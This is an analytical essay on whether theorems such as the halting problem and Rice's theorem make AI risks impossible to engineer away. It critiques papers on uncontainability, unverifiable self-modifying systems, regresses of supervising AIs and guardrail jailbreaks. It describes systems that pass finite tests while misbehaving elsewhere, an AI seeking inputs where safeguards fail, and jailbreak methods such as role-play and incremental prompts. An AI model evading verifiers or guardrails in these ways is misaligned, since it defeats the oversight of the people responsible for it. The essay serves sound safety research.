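# Whether some risks from AI and other technologies are impossible to engineer away

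## What an impossibility result says, and how it differs from a hard problem

Engineers usually treat the dangers of a technology as defects to remove. They stiffen the cables of a bridge that sways and patch a program that crashes. Some writers on artificial intelligence, and on computing more widely, argue that certain dangers follow from the structure of the system, so better engineering cannot remove them. They support this with theorems, the best known of which concern undecidability. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every input. Whether a program will ever do a given thing is usually undecidable. Other writers appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, by which all learning methods do equally well on average over all possible problems, or to proofs from cryptography.

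Critics usually accept the theorems but doubt that they apply to the systems people build, or that safety requires the kind of guarantee the theorems rule out. Judging either doubt requires knowing precisely what such a theorem rules out, which is much less than the phrase "provably impossible" suggests.

### The general form

An impossibility result is a proof that no method of a stated kind can give a stated guarantee for every case in a stated class. With a letter for each part:

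> No method in class M achieves guarantee G for every system in class S under conditions C.

For example, starting with the Greeks, people spent some two thousand years looking for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that there is none. In this case M is the set of compass-and-straightedge constructions, G is exact trisection, S is the set of all angles, and C is the condition that the construction finish after finitely many steps. Changing any one of the four can make the task possible. With two marks on the straightedge (a new M), a construction attributed to Archimedes trisects every angle. If an error of a thousandth of a degree is acceptable (a weaker G), a draughtsman can do it in minutes. If the angle is always a right angle (a smaller S), the construction is simple enough for a school exercise.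 And if the steps may go on forever (a different C), repeated halving works, because a quarter plus a sixteenth plus a sixty-fourth and so on adds up to exactly a third.

A problem that is merely hard can be solved with time, money or a new idea. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025), a textbook on programs that examine other programs, gives the example of whether there are three whole numbers whose cubes add up to 42. The problem stood open from 1954 until 2019, when it was solved, unaltered, after more than a million hours of computing. The only way around an impossibility is to change M, G, S or C, and such a change is called a relaxation.

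Physicists call results of this form no-go theorems. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), a review, defines one as a formal argument that a set of assumptions is jointly incompatible with certain predictions of a theory. If experiments have confirmed those predictions, physicists have to abandon at least one of the assumptions. Engineers and administrators can also change their goals. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023), an essay that criticizes treating the assumptions of such theorems as sacrosanct, makes this point with Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule for merging individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. One condition is that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. The essay suggests that this may be stronger than a body like the Forest Service needs, because strategic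 voting is easier to detect and address when the options have a natural order and information is spread fairly evenly.

Programmers behave much as the essay recommends. Lynch (1989) surveyed impossibility proofs for networks of computers in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *Impossibility proofs*, Lynch observed that most developers who meet a proof that their goal is impossible keep trying anyway. They aren't necessarily being obstinate, because they have some flexibility and may settle for a system that works with "sufficiently high probability". The proof then helps by making them state more clearly what their system does.

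That only helps people who can accept the weaker goal of getting G for most members of S rather than all of them.

### The halting problem

Most impossibility claims about software rest on a theorem about whether one can tell, from the text of a program, if it will eventually stop or run forever. The theorem says this question is undecidable, and it derives from a result Turing (1936) proved in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. The shortest proof takes four steps and appears in a letter to *The Computer Journal* by the British computer scientist Christopher Strachey (1965), who had heard a proof from Turing in 1953 but forgotten it.

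1. Suppose that someone has written a perfect checker, T. Given the text of any program, T always finishes. It returns "halts" if the program would stop when run and "loops" if the program would run forever.
2. Write a program P that begins by calling T on P's own text. If T returns "halts", P goes back to its first line and starts again. If T returns "loops", P stops.
3. Now consider what T returns for P. If T returns "halts", P goes round forever. If T returns "loops", P stops. T is wrong in both cases.
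4. But T, by supposition, is right about every program. So there is no such T.

P can have access to its own text, just as a compiler can compile its own source code. Nothing in the proof depends on how T works, so it covers fast and slow checkers, checkers that learned from data, and checkers that nobody has thought of yet. Its correctness is not in serious doubt. Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, guided a theorem-proving program to a proof for the programming language Pure LISP by suggesting definitions and intermediate lemmas.

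Turing's own argument is deliberately longer, because a more direct one might leave the reader feeling that "there must be something wrong". It deals with machines that print digits, and calls a machine "circle-free" if it goes on printing them forever. Suppose that a checker D can recognise circle-free machines from their descriptions, each of which is a number. We can then build a machine H that goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and runs D on each. H copies the first digit printed by the first machine that D accepts, the second digit printed by the second, and so on. Each of these steps finishes, so H is circle-free, and D must accept H when H reaches its own number. H must then copy a digit of its own output, which it can calculate only by completing the step it is already on. It gets stuck and prints nothing more, so it isn't circle-free. Since D can't classify H correctly either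 way, no such checker can exist.

The result rules out a single method for all cases, a qualification people often drop when they repeat it. Turing thought that, as far as anyone then knew, one might be able to settle any given number of cases, but not by a uniform process. After enough cases, an "essentially new method" would be needed to continue. For any particular program there is always a correct answer, and often somebody can prove it, but sometimes nobody can. Møller and Schwartzbach give a five-line loop that halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one, until it reaches 1. Lothar Collatz conjectured in 1937 that this loop stops for every starting number. By 2020 people had checked every number up to 2 to the power of 68, but nobody had found a proof. Whether the loop always stops is a hard question about one program, while undecidability is a property of the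 infinite collection of such questions.

Another gap between the theorem and the world concerns M. The theorem covers everything an algorithm can do, in a precise sense of "algorithm". It is a further claim that this sense includes whatever a person or a device could work out. Most computer scientists accept that claim, though Turing conceded that arguments for it must fundamentally be appeals to intuition. Anyone who extends the theorem from programs that do the checking to human inspectors relies on it.

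### From halting to behaviour in general

People seldom worry about whether a program stops, but *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) extended undecidability to nearly everything else a program might do. Rice's theorem concerns semantic properties, which describe what a program does rather than how its text is written. Printing the word *password* for some input is a semantic property, while containing that word in the program's text is a syntactic one that any text editor can check. Two programs that respond identically to every input share all their semantic properties, even if their code differs. By Rice's theorem, every semantic property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable.

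Møller and Schwartzbach show why with one line of code. Suppose a checker could decide whether a variable in any program always keeps the same value. Take any program J and write a new program that sets x to 17, runs J, and then sets x to 18. Since x stays at 17 exactly if J never halts, the checker could also decide whether J halts, which no program can do for every J. The same argument works for other semantic properties, with a different action after J, and writers on AI use a harmful action.

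Møller and Schwartzbach prove that no checker can always tell whether some input makes a program fail, even if the checker is only given programs that always stop. Suppose such a checker, F, exists. For any program A, we can build a wrapper that takes an input, runs A on A's own text for as many steps as the input has characters, and fails if A has accepted by then. Otherwise, the wrapper finishes normally. The wrapper always stops, and some input makes it fail if and only if A accepts its own text. Now let Q be a program that takes the text of A, builds the wrapper, and gives it to F. Q accepts if F returns "cannot fail" and rejects if F returns "can fail". Suppose we run Q on its own text. If Q accepts, F has found that Q's wrapper cannot fail, so Q does not accept its own text. If Q rejects, F has found that the wrapper can fail, so Q does accept its own text. Both cases are contradictory,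 so F cannot exist.

All this sounds very sweeping, and a small program helps to bring it down to size:

```
print 0
stop
```

This program is plainly harmless, in any reasonable sense. Rice's theorem is consistent with that, and with proofs of safety for many other programs. Right after stating the general result, Rice remarked that "of course there will exist special methods for particular functions". One can even build an automatic checker from this example, which approves a program if its text matches the two lines above and refuses it otherwise. This checker always finishes and never approves a dangerous program, because it relies on a syntactic property that is sufficient for the semantic one. But it refuses nearly everything, including equally harmless programs such as one that prints 0 twice.

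### Checkers that may answer "don't know"

The two-line checker is sound because it never passes an unsafe system. It is not complete, because a complete checker never rejects a safe system and this one does. The theorems rule out a checker that is sound, is complete, and finishes on every input, but a checker can have any two of these properties. Patrick Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation*, an introduction to a mathematical theory of program checking, lists the ways an automatic tool can fall short. It can run forever on some programs, be unsound (as debugging tools are when they skip some possible executions), or raise false alarms.

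Møller and Schwartzbach warn that people call a verification tool sound if it misses no errors, but call a testing tool sound if all the errors it reports are real, which is nearly the opposite. The first meaning is the relevant one for judging whether a system is safe.

A checker can be sound, meaning that every definite answer it gives is correct, if it is also allowed to return "don't know". For example, a compiler can make a program faster by replacing a variable with a fixed number, but only if the variable never changes. If the compiler's analysis returns "maybe", it leaves the variable alone. A tool that always returns "maybe" is sound but useless, so designers try to increase the share of definite answers. Since no perfect tool exists, someone can always build a better one, a result computer scientists jokingly call the "full employment theorem" for the designers of these tools.

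Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko described a method for proving that programs stop. The method is not guaranteed to finish, and could not be, but it handled a large number of real programs, and a tool built on it, Terminator, found some very subtle errors in Microsoft software. In 2011 Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, argued in the magazine that the method succeeds because programs that stop mostly do so for rather simple reasons, since programmers almost never think of deep ones. That is evidence about code written by people who want it to stop and want to understand why. Someone trying to defeat the tool could write programs on which it fails, though if the checker is sound, the most they could force is a "don't know".

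A safety gate must therefore treat "don't know" as a refusal, so a sound gate turns away some systems that are in fact safe. The theorems also imply that there are infinitely many such systems. If there were only finitely many, one could add them to the checker as a list and get the perfect checker that cannot exist. These systems could still be a tiny share of what people would ever want to run, or nearly all of it. Neither the halting theorem nor Rice's theorem determines that share, and much of the disagreement about AI is about how large it is.

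### Four ways of meaning "it cannot be done"

The halting theorem is the strongest kind of impossibility result. It is unconditional because it assumes only ordinary mathematics and a definition of "algorithm". The only way around it is to solve a less demanding version of the problem.

A weaker claim is that a problem is intractable, meaning that it can be solved in principle, but the time or memory required grows beyond any practical limit in the worst case. The halting problem becomes intractable, rather than impossible, if S is restricted to programs that take no outside input and run on a machine with a fixed amount of memory. Such a machine has only finitely many states, and if it ever returns to an earlier state it will loop forever, so a checker can run the program and watch for a repetition. Every real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking the halting theorem applies to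 none of them, but with even 1,000 bits of memory the number of states has 302 digits, which is far too many for the checker to go through in the worst case.

Lynch counts proofs that a task needs at least a certain amount of resources among impossibility results, which seems right, since a limit on resources is one of the conditions C. But the worst case is the hardest input that exists, or that an adversary could choose, and the typical case may be nothing like it. The standard example is Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula can be made true by assigning true or false to each of its variables. Known methods take exponentially long on their worst inputs. Vardi pointed out in the same editorial that industrial programs for solving it nevertheless perform impressively, and that the problem no longer looks as intractable as it did in the early 1970s.

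Other results are conditional, meaning that the proof relies on an assumption that could be false. A cryptographer may prove that no efficient attack breaks a certain cipher if factoring large numbers is slow, by showing that any such attack would supply a fast way to factor. If somebody finds a fast way to factor, the cipher can be broken even though the proof is correct. Many claims of intractability are also conditional. For instance, the claim that no fast method exists for satisfiability follows from the assumption that P differs from NP, which means roughly that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are slow to solve.

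Finally, people say that something cannot be done because nobody has ever done it. "Large programs always have bugs" is an empirical regularity of this sort. Such a claim may deserve more confidence than a conditional result whose condition is doubtful, because it can rest on thousands of cases and a good explanation of why they turned out as they did. But one counterexample refutes it, and it doesn't show how far the next method might get.

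### Essential and accidental difficulties

The idea that a difficulty can lie in a thing's structure rather than its implementation appeared earlier in software engineering. Following Aristotle, *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides the difficulties of software into essential ones, which are inherent in its nature, and accidental ones, which accompany its production today but are not inherent. For Brooks, the essence of a program is a construct of interlocking concepts that stays the same in any programming language, and the hard part is designing and testing that construct.

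Four properties make software hard to build. It is complex, because no two parts are alike and a bigger program has more different parts, which interact in more ways. It has to conform to institutions and interfaces that other people designed, often arbitrarily. It is constantly under pressure to change, because users of a successful program keep finding new uses for it. And it is invisible, because no drawing captures it as a floor plan captures a building. High-level programming languages, time-sharing and unified programming environments had all brought large gains, but in Brooks's view they had done so by removing accidental difficulties. He concluded that no single development promised even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

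One of the candidates Brooks rejected was program verification, the practice of proving programs correct. Even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and arriving at a complete and consistent specification is the hardest part of the work. This objection would hold even if the halting problem were decidable, because it concerns the choice of G, which no checker can make for the people who want the guarantee.

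One step in the essay is arithmetic and as rigorous as a proof. If accidental difficulties make up no more than nine-tenths of the effort, removing them all cannot yield more than a tenfold gain. But the premise about their share of the effort is an estimate, and Brooks presented it as one, writing "I believe" and "unlikely" rather than making the universal claim a theorem would. The essay also doesn't define a class of methods that a proof could cover. It assesses the candidates of the day one by one, including object-oriented programming, graphical programming and the rule-based expert systems then called artificial intelligence, and judges each inadequate. A new method could therefore overturn the essay's conclusion, but not the halting theorem.

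Brooks also thought that progress on essential difficulties was possible. The second half of the essay recommends buying software instead of building it, trying out prototypes to discover what the client wants, growing a program in small working steps, and training great designers. Brooks wrote that "there is no royal road, but there is a road," and expected a disciplined effort along many such lines to bring a tenfold improvement.

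## The view that advanced AI cannot be verified or contained

Several writers on AI go further than Brooks, who offered a judgement about software in general. They claim that theorems rule out any method for verifying that a highly capable AI is safe, or for containing one that isn't. To be useful, they argue, such an AI has to handle problems that nobody foresaw, so it must be able to carry out, in effect, any computation. No checker for that class of systems is sound, complete and certain to finish. On this view, better engineering cannot help, because the theorems cover every method, including any that an AI might invent.

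With most technologies, people can learn from accidents. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, holds that humanity will get only one chance at the hardest case, a superhuman system that improves itself, and that where human extinction is possible "there is no such thing as partial safety". If so, only a guarantee without exceptions would be worth much, and the theorems rule out such guarantees.

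Most of the theorems in this literature are correct, but the arguments from them to conclusions about AI tend to have gaps.

### Containment and the halting problem

The best-known version of this view comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term superintelligence, meaning a mind smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom had divided proposals for controlling such a machine into those that limit what it can do, for instance by isolating it, and those that shape its goals. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that people could keep the machine perfectly isolated during testing and write a perfectly reliable control strategy in a precise programming language. They argue that even then, no program could determine, for every possible program and input, whether running it would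 harm humans.

Let R be the machine's program and D its input, which is the state of the world. Containment then consists of two functions:

```
Harm(R, D):     return TRUE if running R on D harms humans;
                otherwise return FALSE

Control(R, D):  if Harm(R, D) is TRUE, block the run;
                otherwise allow it
```

Control is trivial to write once Harm exists. To show that Harm cannot exist, the proof uses a third program, which takes any program T and any input I:

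```
HaltHarm(T, I): run T on I
                run HarmHumans
```

Harm would be a program that decides, for any program and input, whether running that program on that input would harm people. HaltHarm is a program that runs a program T on an input I and, if T stops, runs HarmHumans, which stands for any explicit routine that harms people and takes a finite time. Running T harms nobody, because T only computes and has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T stops on I, so a working Harm would solve the halting problem. Harm cannot exist, because no program can solve the halting problem.

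This theorem is correct, but it concerns a checker that must judge every program, whereas the paper's title is about one kind of machine, a superintelligence. Assumption 2 is meant to make the theorem apply to that machine. It requires that R can simulate a universal Turing machine (a program that can run any other program from its description), that D includes every input such a machine can take, and that the language of R contains the operation HarmHumans. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the containment problem is incomputable for a superintelligence.

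Taken literally, the assumption is too weak to support this. Suppose R can run any program it receives but skips every call to HarmHumans. R satisfies all three parts of the assumption but harms nobody, whatever its input, so the correct output of Harm is always FALSE. The paper supports the assumption with Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine. Such a man could work through HaltHarm by hand without having to hurt anyone when he reached the last line.

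The conclusion does follow from a stronger assumption, that R runs any program it finds in its input, including any harmful lines. Holding R fixed then doesn't help, because D can still contain any possible program. An AI agent that executes code from strangers and has enough access to do damage comes fairly close to meeting this assumption. Whether anyone needs to build such a system is a design question.

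Alfonseca and colleagues also use "contain" in a stricter sense than usual. Their control strategy must block the machine when there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act otherwise, so it must be both sound and complete. A strategy that blocks everything would contain the machine in the ordinary sense. They recognize this, but object that total isolation would give up the benefits of having the machine. They have therefore ruled out only containment that does not reduce the machine's usefulness.

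Alfonseca and colleagues reach a much milder practical conclusion than their title suggests. Programmers already use approximate methods on other incomputable problems, such as verifying source code. In the best case, they write, people would face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding if a machine is harmful. A sound checker, though, would err only by refusing harmless systems. Alfonseca and colleagues also observe that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events ending in a nuclear launch, yet people are confident, for all practical purposes, that it won't. They think it unclear whether such confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and concede that computability theory cannot settle the question.

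Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard the problem would be in practice by comparing it to finding "busy beavers". A busy beaver is the machine that, among all those with a given number of internal states, writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping. No single algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, even the five-state case was open. The leading candidate wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other machines were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the case with a computer-checked proof that the candidate was the busy beaver. Alfonseca and colleagues find it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence, with vastly more states, would be harder to judge than a busy beaver. But this is an analogy, and a program's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to judge. A program with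 a million lines that each print a zero is plainly harmless, though it is far bigger than any busy beaver that people have studied.

Writers have since applied the same reasoning to AI agents. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) argues from Rice's theorem that if an agent can freely use a general-purpose programming language, it is impossible to govern the agent by analysing the programs it writes. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (November 2026) relies on an asymmetry in the halting problem. If a program stops, running it for long enough will show this, but no general procedure can confirm that a program will never stop. HaltHarm is safe only if T runs forever, so even with unlimited time, no procedure can eventually approve every safe program while never approving an unsafe one. This result is stronger than undecidability because it also rules out a checker that is allowed to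 never give an answer about unsafe programs.

### Yampolskiy's wider thesis

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made the broadest case that humans cannot control advanced AI. He objects that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, but nobody has shown that controlling AI is solvable. He borrows a distinction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who notes that "impossible" can refer to a mathematical proof from stated axioms or can mean "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy aims to show impossibility in the first sense, with proofs where possible.

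The thesis has four main parts, namely that advanced AI is unverifiable, unpredictable, unexplainable and uncontrollable. A useful guide to how much of it has been proved is a survey that Yampolskiy co-wrote. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sort several dozen results by the mechanism that produces them:

- **Deduction:** a formal method cannot reach every truth of some kind. The halting theorem and Rice's theorem belong here.
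- **Indistinguishability:** different inner workings can produce the same observations, so no amount of data reveals which is present.
- **Induction:** finite experience fits too many possible models. This group includes the no-free-lunch theorems.
- **Trade-offs:** several desirable properties cannot all hold at once, as in Arrow's theorem about group rankings.
- **Intractability:** a solution exists but costs too much time or memory.

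The survey also records whether each result has a proof. Its verdicts on the claims about advanced AI are uneven:

| Claim | What it denies | Verdict of Brcic and Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontainability | Preventing harm by a superintelligence by recognising its intent in advance | Proved (by Alfonseca and colleagues) |
| Unverifiability | Complete verification of proofs, software or intelligent agents | Proved |
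| Unpredictability | Precise and consistent prediction of a smarter system's actions | Proved, but not rigorously: "superhuman" lacks a definition |
| Uncontrollability | Staying safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence | Proved, but not rigorously, and only in degenerate conditions |
| Unexplainability | Explanations that are both fully accurate and comprehensible | Not proved |
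| Incomprehensibility | Complete human understanding of a fully accurate explanation | Not proved in Yampolskiy's version |

The first verdict is too generous, given the gap in Assumption 2. The survey's case for unverifiability relies on Rice's theorem, which does rule out a perfect verifier for all programs. Yampolskiy's *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) adds an infinite regress: any verifier, whether a person or a program, might be faulty and so needs its own verifier. More computing can raise the probability that a proof or a program is free of error, but never to 100 per cent. That seems right, but it is equally true of the proof that there are infinitely many primes. If "unverifiable" means only this, then arithmetic is unverifiable too, and people rely on it without much worry.

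Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) argues by contradiction that no person could predict every decision of a superintelligence. Someone who could do so would be able to make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which by definition is smarter than any person. The proof works for unaided prediction, but someone with a copy of a deterministic chess program can predict all its moves by running the copy, without becoming a better player. Safety also seldom requires predicting each decision. A person who can't predict a strong chess program's next move can still predict that it won't move a bishop like a knight, because the program's rules exclude it. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the proof doesn't rule out imperfect predictions that are good enough, and ask how much predictability would be sufficient.

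The claims that advanced AI is unexplainable and incomprehensible have the weakest support. The original argument treats an explanation as a mathematical proof and applies theorems about what can't be proved. The survey points out that this doesn't specify what an explanation's accuracy is measured against. A patient may learn what matters from a doctor's explanation of a diagnosis even though it isn't a proof.

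In discussing uncontrollability, Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control and illustrates them with a self-driving car whose passenger says, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it has calculated that the passenger would benefit from exercise.

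The only formal argument concerns explicit control. Suppose an AI is given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order, so no AI can obey it. But the problem is that the order contradicts itself, not that the recipient is an AI. Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge that the proof holds for any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even for a person's attempts at self-control. An AI that obeyed every order except the contradictory ones would be under as much explicit control as anyone could want.

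Yampolskiy argues against the other three kinds of control informally. Delegated control hands decisions to the machine, so people are no longer in charge. If the machine serves the wishes that humanity would have after a long period of growth, it serves people whose values differ from those of people now alive. Implicit and aligned control fall between explicit and delegated control, and trade some safety for some control. These are substantial worries about what people should want from AI, but they aren't proofs. Yampolskiy also allows that at some balance between capability and autonomy a system could be very beneficial and "present only a limited degree of risk", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that partial safety doesn't exist.

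Another argument draws on impossibility results from other fields, including control theory and voting theory. Yampolskiy maintains that solving the control problem would require solving sub-problems known to be unsolvable, and would therefore imply that established results are wrong. This would be decisive if controlling an AI meant solving those sub-problems in full generality. But Turing's proof that no general method can determine whether every program halts does not prevent someone from proving that a particular program halts. Similarly, controlling a particular AI need not contradict any of the impossibility results.

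The survey ends with the claim that guarantees of 100 per cent are unobtainable, because deduction has limits and nobody knows the axioms of the physical world, but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". Brcic and Yampolskiy ask how much is enough, but leave the question open.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers both verifying a system as it is now and verifying it after it changes its own code. A verifier might succeed at the first and fail at the second. The paper defines an AGI as a system that can carry out any computation and can modify itself without a fixed limit.

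The main result for a system that stays fixed is a trilemma in which no verifier is sound, complete and tractable at once. Tractable means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. One half of the proof concerns safety in all possible finite environments. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure, so no verifier for this case can be both sound and complete, however long it runs. The other half concerns a single finite environment, where exhaustive search always gives an answer but may take impractically long, as it would for the roughly 10^44 positions in chess.

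The trilemma does follow, but its second half depends on the assumption that some problems solvable with a modest amount of memory have no fast solution (P ≠ PSPACE). Gumbau Mezquita slightly overstates this half by inferring that the worst specifications need exponential time, when the assumption excludes only polynomial time. A verifier could still be sound and fast if it rejected some safe systems.

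The argument about self-modification is newer. Gumbau Mezquita represents it by a rule, Φ, that turns the text of the present program into the text of its successor. Let P be the set of safe behaviours. The question is whether a program and its successor have the same status, both safe or both unsafe. No algorithm can answer this for every program if Φ meets three conditions:

1. Programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike.
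2. Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
3. A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and Φ does not make it safe.

The proof starts from the first condition, which makes keeping the same status under Φ a semantic property of programs. The silent program has this property and the safe program that Φ makes unsafe does not, so the property is nontrivial and, by Rice's theorem, undecidable.

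The reasoning is sound up to this point, but Gumbau Mezquita then wrongly infers that no algorithm can decide whether a system's successor will be safe, even when people know the present system is safe. The theorem is about a checker that must handle all programs, and knowing that a program is safe can make the question much easier. The paper's own example refutes the inference. In it, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and Φ produces a successor that answers only the input 0 and hangs on all others. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, so an algorithm that always returns "no" is correct for all of them.

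A weaker claim would be true, namely that the future safety of a safe system is undecidable under some rules of self-modification, though trivial to decide under others. Suppose, for example, that Φ instead makes the successor hang on every input for which the present program would output a 1. The successor of a safe program is then safe exactly if the present program never outputs a 1, and no checker can always determine that, even for programs that answer every input.

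Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is no longer general. But if a program that answers every input keeps applying a rule that adds 1 to its numerical answers, its behaviour changes at every step, forever, and it still answers every input. The theorem does not cover this rule because the rule never makes a safe program unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts elsewhere in the paper that restricting Φ to a small set of permitted changes can avoid the result, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement. The theorem does not show how much capacity would be lost.

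Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI supervise the first, and a third supervise the second, leads to an endless regress, because the last supervisor is always unverified. A supervisor weaker than the system it oversees will miss some violations, while one strong enough to catch them all must itself be an AGI, and so is just as hard to verify.

The theorem behind this assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, under a rule that can make safe programs unsafe. Designers don't have to build supervisors that way. A supervisor could be a fixed program, and it could also be simpler than what it supervises. Programs that check mathematical proofs are often short enough for people to inspect, yet they can check proofs far longer and more ingenious than anything their programmers could have written. The AI would then have to prove that its actions are safe, and some safe actions would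 not be approved because it had no proof. Gumbau Mezquita also discusses this arrangement, as a sacrifice of speed and availability.

The argument that weak supervisors can always be fooled treats verification as testing. A system could behave well on inputs 0 and 1 at stage 1, on inputs 0 to 2 at stage 2, and so on, but misbehave on all other inputs at each stage. If the tests at each stage cover only the inputs on which it behaves well, the system passes every time despite being unsafe throughout. Gumbau Mezquita proves that such a system exists for every verifier that looks at finitely many inputs and approves when the behaviour on them is correct. This is a fair warning about relying on tests alone, but Gumbau Mezquita extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, on the ground that none can inspect infinitely many inputs. A verifier that reads the program's text doesn't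 have to. If the program is an instruction to print 0 whatever the input, reading it is enough to know the output for every input.

The paper does not predict failure. It acknowledges that whether a particular system ever falls into the gap is an empirical question that no general theorem can answer in advance.

### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

Chatbot companies try to block requests for dangerous information with guardrails, which are filters and rules that screen what users type. Attackers look for wordings that get past them, which is called jailbreaking. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) offers a proof that no set of guardrails can be robust. Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in its May/June 2026 issue.

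The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable if it is strong enough for arithmetic and simple enough for a machine to check proofs from it. Vassilev uses a version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin about the lengths of programs. The set of prompts that a policy blocks is infinite, because a user can always lengthen a blocked prompt with a harmless opening, such as a request about the weather followed by "Ignore this." For a large number n, the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n" is therefore true for infinitely many blocked prompts x, since only finitely many programs have length n or less.

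Suppose the checker could verify a proof of one such statement. A simple program could then search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found a verified pair, and print the prompt. That program contains little more than the number n, which takes only about log n digits to write, so for large n the program is much shorter than n. But the verified proof shows that no program this short can print that prompt. Because of this contradiction, the checker can't verify any of these statements, even though infinitely many are true.

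Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. But the unprovable truths are about how long a program must be to print a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether the filter catches it. Every prompt in the proof is, by definition, one that the policy already blocks, and the search program works only if a machine can list these prompts. The theorem therefore applies in full to a policy that blocks every prompt, even though no prompt can evade that policy.

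A second version of the theorem, for real systems that accept prompts only up to a fixed length, has the same gap and another. In one of this version's two cases, the statement about program length is false. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove that statement as confirming the theorem, but failing to prove a false statement is not a limitation.

The conclusion may still be right for reasons unrelated to Gödel. Vassilev collects many working attacks, including requests hidden in poems or role-play, pictures drawn with keyboard characters, and conversations that become harmful by small steps, and cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. People can disguise a request in endless ways in natural language, and filters have so far done badly at stopping those who try. This empirical pattern is quite strong, and Vassilev's advice also depends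 only on it. In a statement from NIST (2026), Vassilev recommends constantly searching for weaknesses, with the goal that finding a new exploit should take more resources than attackers have.

### The Alignment Trap

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, attempts the broadest proof. It starts from what Yao calls the enumeration paradox: people use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for behaving well in the world, but teaching a machine those rules would require examples covering all of them. Yao then presents five mathematical barriers, "each sufficient on its own". The central one concerns how much computation it takes to check an existing system.

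Yao represents a system as a function from m-bit inputs to outputs, each of them safe or unsafe, and shows that deciding whether all the outputs are safe is coNP-complete. A problem is in the class coNP if a "no" answer can be demonstrated quickly, as it can here by giving one input with an unsafe output. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and if P differs from NP, no method solves them quickly in every case. To prove hardness, Yao takes any logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a system that treats each input as an assignment of values to the variables. The output is safe exactly when that assignment makes the formula true. All the outputs are therefore safe exactly when the formula is true under every assignment, and deciding that is a standard coNP-complete problem.

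This proof is sound, but its result is conditional and concerns the worst case. It uses the complement of Boolean satisfiability, a problem on which industrial programs do well despite the same kind of worst case. Yao replies that a capable AI with bad goals would seek out the rare inputs on which safeguards fail, so every deployment would tend towards the worst case. This argument has some force for an AI that chooses its own situations, but less for the verifier's task, which is hard only if the system's code is as tangled as the hardest formulas.

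Yao also claims that the barrier remains when people tolerate a small rate of error, but the proof covers only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ. Since there are 2ᵐ inputs, a single unsafe input produces an error rate of exactly 2⁻ᵐ. A tolerance below that permits no unsafe inputs, so the relaxed problem still requires perfect safety.

The proof does not apply to a tolerance of one failure in a billion once inputs reach 30 bits, because there are then 1,073,741,824 possible inputs and the tolerance allows one of them to be unsafe. Yao takes one in a billion as the standard that society would demand, and places it "squarely within this intractable region" for any sufficiently complex system. But more complex systems are further outside the proof's reach, because the threshold shrinks as inputs get longer. For 1,000-bit inputs, about two lines of text, the proof covers only tolerances below roughly one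 in 10 to the power of 301.

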